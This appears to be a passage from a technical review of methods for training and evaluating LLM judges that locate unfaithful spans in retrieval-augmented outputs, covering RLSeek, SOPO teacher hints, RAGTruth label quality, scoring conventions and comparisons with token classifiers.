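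Most of the improvement depends on the penalty. With the same instructions but no penalty, span-F1 was only half a point above GRPO. The judge began to paraphrase, and the average longest match fell to 50–60 percent of a quote's length. With the penalty, it reached nearly 100 percent within 50 training steps. Asking for quotes in the prompt also had little effect on large models without further training: GPT-5 went from 42.2 to 43.2 and o3 from 51.2 to 52.1. Qwen3-14B gained more, from 33.7 to 38.2.

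Rewarding exact quotation improves detection, but it is less clear why. The quotes may make the judge check more carefully, or the penalty may help by giving GRPO a signal when the span scores are tied. Testing a penalty unrelated to the source, such as one on the layout of the steps, would help distinguish these explanations.

In one of the paper's cases, the CAPO judge's final answer contradicted its reasoning. The response being judged compared two logical fallacies, the ad hominem attack and "poisoning the well", and made claims about their timing that the source passages did not support. The CAPO judge identified two long spans as unfaithful, repeated them in its next step and then returned an empty list. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of quoted evidence, though the reward's bias towards empty lists could produce the same result. The RLSeek judge quoted the definitions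 of both fallacies and marked two of the claims about timing, for a span-F1 of 0.62.

Huang and colleagues also tested RLSeek on NewsSum, a private dataset of summaries that each draw on several news articles. Half of its 2,000 training summaries and half of its 1,000 test summaries are unfaithful. The 7B RLSeek judge had a span-F1 of 55.0, compared with 53.5 for CAPO, 53.4 for GRPO and 30.2 for supervised fine-tuning. The lead over CAPO is about the same as on RAGTruth, but outside researchers can't check the data. RLSeek also beat CAPO on each RAGTruth task when the judges had trained only on the other two. Because the RLSeek judge settled on four or five quotes per response, its reasoning ended up about as long as the other judges' reasoning.

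### When every attempt fails

SOPO, short for Socratic Guided Policy Optimization, comes from the company Patsnap. Dong and colleagues designed it for hard inputs on which every attempt in a GRPO group scores zero. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability that a group contains both successes and failures when each attempt either succeeds or fails:

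1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and G is the number of attempts. Dong and colleagues use groups of eight. If p is 1 percent, a group gives a signal only 8 percent of the time, and their training goes through the data just four times. Groups of 64 would raise this to 47 percent but take eight times the computation on every input, including the easy ones. Even then, every attempt would fail on some inputs. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition mathematics problems.

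When Dong and colleagues trained a judge for span detection with GRPO, only 41 percent of the outputs remained for updates. Their software uses dynamic sampling, which drops groups that give no signal. The discarded groups presumably include many faithful responses that the judge correctly left unmarked every time, as well as the hard cases.

The judge's outputs also became more alike during training. Entropy, which measures how varied a model's choices are, fell almost to zero by step 600 of 632 in both the GRPO and CAPO runs. Attempts that are nearly identical earn about the same reward, so the judge had little to learn from late in training.

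### Hints that withhold the answer

SOPO lets the judge retry with feedback from a teacher, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, a fixed model with 80 billion parameters. The judge first reasons and lists spans as usual. If its span-F1 reaches 0.6, the exchange ends. If not, there is a 0.6 probability that the teacher gives feedback, and the judge then tries again with its earlier attempt and the feedback in its context. The judge gets at most six attempts.

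Dong and colleagues set the threshold below 1 to avoid fitting the judge to errors in the annotations. In the restaurant example, a judge that listed "takeout options, and catering services" would have a span-F1 of 0.62 and get no hint, but its reward would still be lower than for the exact span.

The teacher's feedback has two paragraphs. The first identifies the earliest wrong step in the judge's reasoning and briefly explains why it departs from the source. The second contains a leading question and an instruction to re-examine that step. The paper calls this feedback "answer-agnostic", but the teacher's prompt includes the correct answer along with an instruction never to reveal it. The hint can still reveal much of the answer. For example, if step 2 of the judge's reasoning accepts the catering claim, an instruction to re-examine step 2 nearly identifies the unfaithful span.

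To discourage the judge from relying on help, the reward falls with the number of attempts, k:

reward = average span-F1 over all attempts × (1 − 0.2 × (k − 1))

A judge that scores 0, receives a hint and then scores 0.8 has an average score of 0.4 and a reward of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A judge that scores 0.8 on its first attempt gets a reward of 0.8. Averaging over all attempts removes the incentive to fail on purpose to get a hint. A judge that uses all six attempts gets no reward.

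Suppose one of the eight exchanges on a hard input ends with a reward of 0.32 and the other seven end with 0. The successful exchange has an advantage of +2.65, and the others have −0.38 each. Without the hint, all eight would have received a reward of 0, and the judge would have learned nothing from this input.

But the advantage applies to the whole exchange, so training also reinforces the failed attempt that came before the hint. *SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a similar method for science questions, avoids this by rewarding each attempt separately. When Liu, Pan and colleagues removed the discount for assisted answers, unaided accuracy with their stronger teacher fell from 76.2 to 70.6 percent, because the model had learned to use help instead of learning to answer alone. The reinforcement learning method they had started from reached 73.9 percent. Dong and colleagues don't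 report a version of SOPO without its discount, so this is the closest evidence that the discount matters.

### Results from the same starting point

Dong and colleagues started SOPO from the same fine-tuned 4B judge as their GRPO and CAPO versions. None of the judges received hints during testing.

| Training method | Span-F1 | Precision | Recall | Verdict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.2 | 66.4 | 55.1 | 84.0 |
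| CAPO | 60.4 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 83.9 |
| SOPO | 63.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 | 84.8 |

Most of SOPO's lead over GRPO is in recall, as one would expect if the hints let the judge learn from errors it used to miss on every attempt. SOPO also left fewer test responses with a span-F1 near zero. Its verdict F1 is almost the same as the judge's 84.7 before reinforcement learning, so the hints helped the judge locate errors but did little to help it decide whether a response has any.

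Over ten test runs per method, SOPO led GRPO by an average of 3.85 points of span-F1, with a 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 6.6. The teacher adds 19 percent to the training computation, but this doesn't explain the gain. An earlier version of the SOPO judge, saved after about as much computation as GRPO's whole run, was still 3.5 points ahead.

Dong and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, so the interval doesn't cover variation between training runs. They also selected the ten test runs for each method by span-F1. The gain was 1.9 points for a 1.7B judge, 3.1 for the 4B judge and only 0.4 for an older 8B judge, which they attribute to the 8B model's weaker reasoning.

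### Which hints help

Dong and colleagues repeated the training with other kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Span-F1 |
|---|---|
| Analysis and question (SOPO) | 63.3 |
| Question only | 62.3 |
| Analysis and question, with facts from the answer | 61.7 |
| Short instruction, such as "Please check the numbers again" | 60.8 |
| Analysis only | 59.5 |
| None (GRPO) | 60.2 |

Asking the judge to try again with a vague instruction is barely better than giving it no feedback. The guiding question seems to matter most. Adding the analysis gains about one more point, which is small given the wide intervals for these comparisons. Dong and colleagues argue that the analysis is essential for subtle errors. It raised F1 from 0.40 to 0.56 in one group of very short spans, but that group covers only half a percent of the length range, so it can contain only a handful of responses.

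The version that revealed facts from the answer had higher rewards than SOPO early in training and almost the same at the end, but it did worse on the test. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in mathematics, where hints containing part of a solution made training rewards rise sharply while test accuracy stagnated.

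Xia and colleagues' work on hints offers an explanation. For each correct output that a model writes with a hint, they compare its log probability with and without the hint, and they call the average difference the hint reliance, ρ. If the model succeeds with probability p_hint when it has the hint, its chance without the hint is at least

p_hint × e^(−ρ)

With p_hint at 0.5, a reliance of 1 guarantees a success rate of at least 18 percent without the hint, while a reliance of 5 guarantees only 0.3 percent. A hint such as "Which services does the record list?" leads to reasoning that the judge might have written anyway, whereas a hint stating that the record doesn't mention catering gives the judge the result of the check. Dong and colleagues don't measure this reliance, so the explanation is untested for SOPO.

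The teacher doesn't have to be a stronger model. With a 4B teacher, the 4B judge still reached 62.2. Access to the answer may make the teacher's job easy enough for a small model. In the experiments on science questions, however, teachers that could see the answer usually gave worse results, which that work attributes to leaked answers and hints worked out backwards from the solution.

### Imitating the teacher

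A simpler way to use the teacher is to train the judge to copy its reasoning. Dong and colleagues gave the same 80B model 10,000 training inputs with the correct span lists, had it write the reasoning, and fine-tuned the judge on the results. This judge had an average span-F1 of 50.1, compared with 63.3 for SOPO.

The hints account for only part of this 13-point lead. GRPO without hints averaged 59.5, so ordinary reinforcement learning beat imitation by about nine points. Imitation also left the judge well below its starting score of 58.7. The teacher knew the answer when it wrote its reasoning, so the judge may have learned to copy arguments for a known answer without learning how to find one. The judge's original fine-tuning had also copied another model's reasoning, but only from attempts selected for their span-F1. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against imitating a teacher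 that already knows the answer than against imitation in general.

### Shorter outputs and other datasets

SOPO's judge also wrote shorter responses on RAGTruth, averaging 751 tokens, 40 percent fewer than the GRPO judge's 1,250. Its average latency was 47 percent lower, at 254 milliseconds instead of 478. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the discount for extra attempts, but the discount depends on the number of attempts, not tokens, so it could shorten the reasoning only indirectly, if at all.

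They also tested the judges on four datasets that they had not used for training. The scores are averages over ten test runs.

| Dataset | Measure | GRPO | CAPO | SOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA | Span-F1 | 72.5 | 72.7 | 73.9 |
| Math-Shepherd (614 solutions) | Span-F1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 89.0 |
| LLM-AggreFact, without RAGTruth | Balanced accuracy | 72.6 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| HaluEval | Accuracy | 67.5 | 69.2 | 69.8 |

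SOPO has the highest average on all four datasets, but the 95 percent interval for its lead over CAPO excludes zero only on Math-Shepherd and HaluEval. When Dong and colleagues matched SOPO's computation to GRPO's, SOPO had no clear lead over CAPO on any of the four. Math-Shepherd is also a different task, because the judge has to find wrong steps in mathematical solutions rather than statements that a source doesn't support.

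### Two reasons why training stalls

SOPO's 63.3 is a pooled score and RLSeek's 60.1 is an average over tasks, so they are not directly comparable. Averaged over tasks, SOPO scores 61.9, about 3 points higher than GRPO from the same starting point (58.8). RLSeek's gains over GRPO are similar, at 3.1 points for 7B and 3.5 for 14B.

The similar gains may partly share a cause, since both methods create differences in reward where the span scores alone would tie. Such differences are not enough on their own, because SOPO's short instructions also gave the judge a chance to turn a failure into a success, yet they added less than a point. The judge improved more when the feedback directed it to a particular part of its reasoning, and in RLSeek it improved when the reward made it return to the exact words of the source. Span training therefore seems to stall partly because hard inputs provide no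 signal, and partly because a score for the final list gives the judge too little information about how to check a claim.

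## How reliable the labels and scores are

Every span reward described so far compares a judge's output with spans that people marked. Researchers also use such marks to decide which of two judges is better, often when their scores differ by only a point or two. Both uses depend on how complete and consistent the marks are, and on how researchers turn them into a score.

### How well the annotators agreed

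Niu and colleagues hired RAGTruth's annotators through a professional vendor at $25 an hour. Each screen showed a source text and all six models' responses to it. Two annotators labeled each response, and they agreed 91.8 percent of the time on whole responses and 78.8 percent on spans.

Some agreement on verdicts would happen by chance. If both annotators flagged 43.1 percent of responses at random, which is the share in the final labels, they would still agree on 51 percent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it would be about

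(0.918 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510) = 0.83

which is high. The span figure is harder to interpret, because Niu and colleagues don't say how much overlap counts as agreement. It therefore can't serve as a ceiling for a judge's span-F1.

Two annotators can also agree and both be wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with a label for each sentence, reports that after two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77 percent of the time and two who agreed were right 89 percent of the time. If annotators made their mistakes independently, two who agreed would be right at least 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²), or 92 percent, of the time. The reported 89 percent is lower, which suggests that annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

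Other labels depend on a convention about what counts as unfaithful. Niu and colleagues tagged 13.5 percent of RAGTruth's marked spans as possibly true statements that the source doesn't mention, and 11.5 percent as cases where the response treats an empty field as "no". An annotator with looser standards might accept both kinds, which make up as much as a quarter of the marked spans. The first kind accounts for 29 percent of the spans in question answering, and the second for 59 percent in GPT-4's data-to-text articles.

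### Errors that the annotators missed

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two re-annotations of RAGTruth's test data. Blue Guardrails published the first, RAGTruth++, in 2025. Two annotators independently reviewed 408 summaries and answers, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

This tenfold increase probably overstates the problem in RAGTruth as a whole, because the 408 responses originally had unusually few marked spans. They averaged 0.21 each, compared with 0.37 per summary and 0.49 per answer in the full dataset.

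Yu, Zhang and colleagues made the second re-annotation, RAGTruth-Enhance, which covers 2,675 test responses in all three tasks. A language model first checked every response and disagreed with the original labels on 1,546 of them. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed each of these and settled their differences by discussion. They marked errors in 676 responses that originally had none. The new labels raise the unfaithful share of the test set from 35 percent to about 59 percent and mark 3.1 times as many spans.

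The researchers sorted the 3,540 added spans by type.

| Type of added span | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 38.6% | The summary calls a country "a common route" to another; the source says only that it is the easiest place to enter from |
| Wrong number or logic | 25.4% | "100 passengers and 5 crew", where the source has 100 people in total |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% | The summary presents tentative legal analysis as settled |
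| Outside knowledge | 8.1% | "John Doe", where the source names "Joe Doe" |
| Other | 10.3% | |

The passenger count and the name are plain mistakes. The "common route" is less certain, and an annotator could reasonably leave it unmarked. The new labels therefore combine corrections with a stricter standard, and it isn't clear how much of the increase comes from each.

The method could also favour some detectors. People reviewed only the responses on which a language model disagreed with the original labels, and the researchers then used the new labels to test their own detector, which also relies on a language model. However, they checked 70 of the responses on which the model and the original labels agreed, and found the labels more than 98 percent accurate.

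The RAGTruth subset of LLM-AggreFact may share some of these gaps. Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on a cleaned version, so their scores aren't directly comparable with results on the original labels.

### Marks that may not belong

Annotators can also make the opposite error and mark text that the source supports. Huang and Lane looked at such errors while analysing a detector's failures on SHAM-Bench, which combines 6,461 responses from six datasets.

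| Dataset | Responses | Kind of text | Unfaithful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 2,675 | Answers, articles, summaries | 3–4% |
| Zhou | 1,995 | Summaries | 46.6% |
| Zhou | 479 | Translations | 13.6% |
| FaithBench | 745 | Summaries | 15.4% |
| FAVABench | 261 | Answers to open questions | 14.2% |
| Mu-SHROOM | 154 | Answers to open questions | 32.6% |
| HalluEntity | 152 | Biographies | 22.7% |

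The Zhou data dates from 2021, and much of it comes from models that predate today's large language models. In the last three datasets, the models wrote without a source text. Huang and Lane added passages that GPT-5 retrieved, but the original annotators had marked factual errors, not conflicts with those passages. Some marks may therefore be factually correct but unsupported by the source that the detector sees.

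The detector was GPT-5-mini, prompted to reason and then list spans. Its output overlapped with 7,542 of the 10,066 marked spans, or 74.9 percent. Any overlap counted, so a detector that marked every word would have reached 100 percent. GPT-5.4 then sorted the 2,524 spans that the detector missed completely. It attributed 64 percent to human labelling error, 14 percent to overgeneralisation, 11 percent to unsupported details, 7 percent to misattribution and 3 percent to subjective language.

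The labelling errors come to about 1,600 spans, or 16 percent of all the marks, but this category is broad. It includes text that the source supports, fragments, duplicate marks and errors that the detector located in slightly different words. No person checked GPT-5.4's classifications, and Huang and Lane call the shares approximate. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, found that language models tend to rate summaries as more faithful than people do. A model with that tendency would classify too many spans as labelling errors. The 64 percent also covers all six datasets, so the rate for RAGTruth alone could be quite different.

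### Disagreement about boundaries

Even when the detector found the right error, it often marked a different stretch of text than the annotators did. On average, its spans were 23 words longer than the annotators' when they were too long and 31 words shorter when they were too short. The prompt may explain part of the shortfall, because it specified the shortest possible spans, while some of the datasets use broad ones.

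Span-F1 doesn't distinguish this kind of disagreement from missed errors. Suppose one detector finds every error but marks twice as much text as the annotators did, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Another marks half of the unfaithful text and nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Both have a span-F1 of 0.67, although only the second detector missed any unfaithful text.

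In one SHAM-Bench example, the detector checked a machine translation of a Chinese patent and got an F1 of 0.08. Its precision was 1/24 and its recall was 1/2, which would result if the annotators marked two tokens and the detector marked 24, with one in common. But the translation uses "plug" for a socket and "uphill slopes" for lift-off ramps, so the detector may have been right to mark more. When Huang and Lane scored the same output by sentence, the F1 was 1. Across the whole benchmark, the detector scored 0.498 by span and 0.691 by sentence.

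Boundaries matter most for short spans, which are common in RAGTruth. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a median span length of five tokens, with 10.5 percent of spans containing a single token. Suppose a summary mentions "the plaintiff, John Doe" and the source calls him Joe. An annotator could mark only the first name or the whole name. The table shows span-F1 for three outputs that all identify this error.

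| Judge marks | Annotators marked "John" | Annotators marked "John Doe" |
|---|---|---|
| "John" | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "John Doe" | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| "the plaintiff, John Doe" | 0.30 | 0.52 |

If the annotators marked the two-word name, adding "the plaintiff" cuts the reward almost in half.

GRPO can exaggerate small differences in where spans start and end because it scores each output against its group. Suppose a response contains the wrong name, "John Doe", and the annotators marked both words. All four of the judge's attempts find the error, but two mark only "John". Those two get a reward of 0.67 and the others get 1, so their advantages are −1 and +1. These are as large as the advantages in a group where half of the attempts miss the error completely. Once a judge reliably finds an error, further training on that response teaches it only where these annotators tend to start and end their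 spans.

### Pooling characters or averaging responses

Published span scores also depend on how a paper combines the results for different responses. One method pools the characters. If P and G are the sets of characters that the detector and the annotators marked in a response, then

pooled precision = sum of |P ∩ G| / sum of |P|

pooled recall = sum of |P ∩ G| / sum of |G|

where each sum runs over all the responses, and F1 combines the two as usual. A faithful response that the detector leaves unmarked adds nothing to any of the sums. The other method calculates an F1 for each response, gives 1 for a correct empty list, and averages the results.

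Suppose 80 of 100 responses are faithful and a detector never flags anything. Pooling gives it an F1 of 0, because it found no unfaithful text. Averaging the per-response scores, 80 ones and 20 zeros, gives it 0.80.

Huang and Lane don't say how they score empty lists, but their results show that they average scores across responses instead of pooling the spans. On responses with no marked errors, Qwen3-4B scored 0.13 without reasoning and 0.67 with it. Pooling would give 0 in both cases. Their F1 scores also differ from the harmonic mean of their precision and recall. For GPT-5-mini on Mu-SHROOM, a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.94 would give a pooled F1 of 0.69, but the reported score is 0.642.

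The next table compares the two methods on RAGTruth. The pooled scores for LettuceDetect come from Dong and colleagues, and those for Llama-2-13B come from Niu and colleagues, who fine-tuned it. The averaged scores are Huang and Lane's, multiplied by 100. The first row is calculated from Su and colleagues' counts of unfaithful responses.

| Detector | Summaries, pooled | Summaries, averaged | Answers, pooled | Answers, averaged | Articles, pooled | Articles, averaged |
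|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 | 77.3 | 0 | 81.7 | 0 | 35.7 |
| LettuceDetect-Large | 44.6 | 69.5 | 64.4 | 83.3 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 38.8 | 83.5 | 58.2 | 86.5 | 53.5 | 65.4 |

Averaging raises the scores most on summaries and answers, where most responses are faithful. It also changes which detector scores higher. On summaries, LettuceDetect leads by 5.8 points with pooling but trails by 14 with averaging. Its averaged score on summaries is also lower than that of a detector that flags nothing.

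In another SHAM-Bench result, automatic prompt optimisation raised Olmo-3-7B-Think's score on RAGTruth's answers from about 54 to 79. With the optimised prompt, the model scored 74.6 on summaries and 36.0 on articles. All three scores are within three points of what a model would get by never flagging anything, so the new prompt may mostly have made the model stop flagging spans.

Averaging doesn't explain the whole gap between the papers. By Niu and colleagues' verdict scores, their model flagged 112 of the 204 unfaithful summaries and 63 faithful ones, leaving the other 633 faithful summaries unmarked. Even with perfect spans in all 112, its average would be (633 + 112) / 900, or 82.8, slightly below the 83.5 on SHAM-Bench. The model may have behaved a little differently there, or the scoring program may have ignored phrases that it couldn't find in the response.

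Su and colleagues' training reward works like the averaged score, but researchers usually test the judges with a score computed over pooled characters. A judge can therefore get a higher training reward by flagging less, even as its test recall falls.

### Averaging or pooling the tasks

Su and colleagues average span-F1 over the three RAGTruth tasks, while Dong and colleagues pool them. The same choice affects verdict scores. Pooling gives data-to-text the most influence because that task supplies 579 of the 943 unfaithful test responses, and its verdicts are also the easiest to get right. The fine-tuned Llama-2-13B has a pooled verdict F1 of 78.7, but its three task scores average 71.8. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports averages over the tasks, so 71.8 is the fair figure to compare with its results.

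The same model's span-F1 is 52.7 when pooled and 50.2 when averaged, a larger difference than the gain from several of the training methods described earlier.

SHAM-Bench's overall score is a plain average of six task scores, so its 152 biographies count as much as its 3,640 summaries. Within a task, every response has equal weight, so the Zhou data determines more than half of the summarisation score.

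Papers that count words or tokens need a rule for partly marked ones. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, a word counts as unfaithful if the annotators marked more than half of its characters. Huang and Lane count a token as unfaithful if the annotators marked any part of it. The measured share of unfaithful text also varies with the method. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) finds that 5.4 percent of the characters in RAGTruth's test answers are unfaithful, while SHAM-Bench's figure is 4.1 percent, counted in words and averaged over responses.

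### What a judge learns from faulty labels

Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out because they push a judge in different directions, but consistent ones teach it the annotators' habits. This effect can be strong with a span-F1 reward. A judge with an expected span-F1 of 0.5 gets a higher expected reward from listing spans than from listing nothing only if the chance that the annotators marked something is above two thirds. So if they miss more than a third of the errors of some kind, a judge that finds one in an otherwise faithful response does better by listing nothing, even when it is certain the error is real. If its spans would match the annotators' perfectly, this happens only when they miss more than half.

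RAGTruth may well exceed these limits for subtle errors. The original annotators marked nothing in about 42 percent of the responses that RAGTruth-Enhance labels unfaithful. They presumably caught most of the obvious errors but missed many of the subtle ones, so a judge trained on their annotations would learn to do the same.

Partly marked responses have a similar effect. If a response contains two errors of equal length and the annotators marked only one, a judge that lists both gets a span-F1 of 0.67, while a judge that lists only the marked error gets 1.

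GRPO gives some of these labelling mistakes more weight as the judge improves. Suppose the judge correctly flags an unfaithful response in 15 of 16 attempts, but the label says "faithful". The one attempt that returns an empty list then gets an advantage of +3.87. Late in training, when most correctly labelled responses no longer give a signal, a few wrong labels can supply a large share of the remaining signal. This may also have happened when Yang and colleagues trained a detector against a generator that never improved.

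LettuceDetect, a classifier trained on RAGTruth, has the scores one would expect if the original labels were incomplete. On those labels, its two versions have a span precision of 59 to 65 percent and a recall of 52 to 54 percent. With the newer labels, Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured higher precision and lower recall: 72.7 and 29.4 percent on RAGTruth-Enhance, and 91.2 and 13.5 percent on RAGTruth++. Many of the spans it flags count as errors only under the new labels, and it misses most of the errors that the original annotators missed. Any detector's recall would probably fall on a test with three times as many labeled spans, but the researchers' own detector, which was not trained on RAGTruth, reached a recall of 58.6 percent on RAGTruth-Enhance. Its precision was only 39.9 percent, partly because it tends to mark whole sentences.

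Detectors also learn how much text to flag. Huang and Lane found that the Llama model fine-tuned on RAGTruth flagged little text in summaries from any dataset, including the Zhou data, where almost half of the words are unfaithful. A detector trained on PsiloQA, where 96 percent of the training responses contain an error, flagged too much.

Better training labels would address these problems more directly than a new reward, but RAGTruth-Enhance covers only the test responses, so the training responses would need the same review.

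## Binary classifiers and how generative judges compare with them

LettuceDetect has about 0.4 billion parameters and generates no reasoning, but it locates unfaithful text in RAGTruth about as well as some reasoning judges at least ten times its size. This raises the question of what a developer gains from a judge that generates reasoning.

### Scoring sentences

A sentence classifier treats each sentence of a response as a claim and estimates how likely the source is to support that claim. Huang and Lane describe two such classifiers, MiniCheck and AlignScore.

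MiniCheck was trained on data generated in two ways, neither of which required people to mark errors by hand. The first method split a claim into single facts and built a document that spread the evidence over several sentences. The second used summaries of a real document as claims, then deleted sentences from the document, which left some claims without support.

AlignScore is a classifier trained on 15 existing datasets to judge whether one text contains all the information in another without contradicting it. Its training data also includes supported examples made by translating text into another language and back, and unsupported ones made by masking words and filling the gaps with new ones. When the source is long, AlignScore cuts it into chunks and compares each sentence of the output with every chunk. This can fail when the evidence is spread across chunks. For example, to check that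 a restaurant closes later on Friday than on Sunday, the classifier needs both days' hours in the same chunk.

A program then has to turn the sentence scores into one verdict. Suppose the restaurant article has ten sentences. Nine have a support score of 0.95, and the one about catering has 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.5, the article would pass as faithful if the program used the average score, 0.87, but not if it used the lowest. Using the lowest score fits the definition of faithfulness, but it makes longer faithful responses more likely to be flagged. If the classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of supported sentences, independently of each other, it will flag 18 percent of faithful responses with ten sentences and 33 percent of those with twenty.

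Sentence scores also locate errors only roughly. If the catering sentence has 120 characters and the annotators marked 17 of them, marking the whole sentence gives a span-F1 of 0.25.

### Labelling tokens

LettuceDetect gives every token of the response its own score. Its base is ModernBERT, an encoder, which is a language model that processes a whole text at once instead of writing one token after another. The encoder reads the source, the question and the response together, and training minimises

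loss = −Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

The sum runs over the tokens of the response. The label yᵢ is 1 if the annotators marked token i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the predicted probability that token i is unfaithful. A 150-token response therefore provides 150 separate loss terms, whereas GRPO gives the judge one reward per attempt.

The cut-off for flagging a token also affects where spans begin and end. If the unfaithful span is "catering services" and the two words score 0.9 and 0.4, a cut-off of 0.5 marks only "catering", which gives a span-F1 of 0.64. A cut-off of 0.3 marks both words.

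The highest token score can serve as the score for the whole response. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) uses this method with a much larger classifier, made by attaching a small scoring network to a middle layer of Qwen3-4B. That model is the same size as several of the generative judges, so a token classifier doesn't have to be a small encoder.

### Verdicts on RAGTruth

If a generative judge and a classifier score differently, the cause could be written reasoning, reinforcement learning, training on marked spans, or the base model.

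The table gives response-level F1 on RAGTruth. Most of the figures come from Dong and colleagues, and HA-GRM's comes from Yu and colleagues. RAG-HAT is a fine-tuned 8B language model. The 7B detector is the one from the self-play experiments that lists spans without reasoning, measured before any self-play.

| Detector | Summaries | Answers | Articles | Pooled | Average of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
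| LettuceDetect-Large | 59.7 | 70.2 | 88.5 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| RAG-HAT | 67.6 | 74.8 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 7B, no reasoning, SFT | 69.9 | 75.3 | 91.5 | – | 78.9 |
| 4B, reasoning, SFT | 73.6 | 73.0 | 91.7 | 84.7 | 79.4 |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO | 69.5 | 71.7 | 91.7 | 84.0 | 77.6 |
| 4B, reasoning, SOPO | 71.9 | 72.7 | 92.0 | 84.8 | 78.9 |
| HA-GRM | 69.5 | 67.8 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 73.7 |

Reinforcement learning makes no clear difference to the 4B judge's verdicts. Over ten test runs, SOPO led GRPO by an average of 1.6 points (95 percent interval: 0.0 to 3.3).

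The 4B judge and LettuceDetect both learned from RAGTruth's marked spans, so span supervision can't explain why the judge does better. Reasoning could explain it, since the judge was 5.5 points ahead after supervised fine-tuning alone. But the 7B detector writes no reasoning and comes within half a point of the 4B judge when the tasks are weighted equally.

The base model is a more likely explanation. LettuceDetect is by far the smallest detector in the table. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model to list spans without reasoning. It reached a pooled F1 of 81.8 on RAGTruth, between LettuceDetect and the larger models. The base model's age seems to matter as well as its size, because Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, a larger model from 2023, and it reached only 78.7.

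HA-GRM has the lowest pooled score, but it never trained on data-to-text articles. On summaries and answers alone, its pooled F1 is 68.7. That is higher than the 64.6 of LettuceDetect-Large, a small classifier that also trained on both tasks, but lower than the scores of RAG-HAT (70.9), SOPO (72.3) and the 4B judge after supervised fine-tuning (73.3).

Dong and colleagues' comparison also includes Grounded in Context, a retrieval-based detector with an F1 of 86.2 on summaries and 90.1 on answers, far above every other system. Its overall score of 83.1 is misleading because it comes from averaging precision and recall over the tasks, while the other overall scores are pooled. Pooling its results gives about 78. On articles, its precision is 64.4 percent, almost exactly what a detector would get by flagging every article.

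### Large prompted models flag too much

Large general-purpose models not trained on RAGTruth find nearly every unfaithful response but also flag many faithful ones. The counts below are calculated from the reported precision and recall and the 943 unfaithful responses in the test set. The remaining responses, about 1,750, are faithful.

| Detector | Unfaithful responses found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
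| LettuceDetect-Large | 736 | 180 |
| HA-GRM | 675 | 111 |
| SOPO | 772 | 105 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 847 | 553 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 877 | 698 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 931 | 1,139 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 missed only 12 unfaithful responses but flagged about two thirds of the faithful ones. Larger models did worse in Yu and colleagues' tests of prompted Qwen3 models, with F1 falling from 74.6 at 4 billion parameters to 72.3 at 8 billion, 70.4 at 32 billion and about 66 at 235 billion.

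Some of these false alarms are probably real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed, so the prompted models may be better than they look. Even so, someone reviewing everything DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged would have to read more than three quarters of all the responses.

### Spans on RAGTruth

The comparison gives a different result for spans. All the detectors in the next table were trained on RAGTruth's marked spans. Dong and colleagues estimated the pooled score for RL4HS.

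| Detector | Reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Summaries | Answers | Articles | Pooled span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-Large | no | no | 44.6 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 58.9 |
| 4B, SFT | yes | no | 52.3 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 58.7 |
| RL4HS, 14B | yes | yes | 57.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 58.3 |
| 4B, GRPO | yes | yes | 53.2 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 60.2 |
| 4B, SOPO | yes | yes | 55.7 | 63.9 | 66.0 | 63.3 |

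After supervised fine-tuning alone, the reasoning judge is no better at locating errors than a classifier a tenth of its size. Reinforcement learning then gives it an advantage in span-F1 but does little to improve its verdicts. Some of the span-F1 gain may be due to the extra training examples.

LettuceDetect narrowly leads RL4HS when the tasks are pooled, but RL4HS leads by 58.3 to 56.3 when each task has equal weight. LettuceDetect is almost ten points better on answers, while RL4HS is 13 points better on summaries.

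Generating spans as text does not by itself make a model better than a classifier at finding them. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, an 8B Llama model fine-tuned to list spans without reasoning scored 47.6 on summaries, three points above LettuceDetect, but only 39.8 on answers, almost 25 points below it. The Llama model was trained for only one epoch on about 8,000 examples, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

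A cleaner test would train one base model on the same labeled spans in three ways: as a token classifier, as a generator that lists spans immediately, and as a judge that reasons first. Ridder and colleagues show that the token classifier is practical with Qwen3-4B, but they trained it on their own dataset, so its results can't be compared directly with those of the 4B judges.

### Away from the training data

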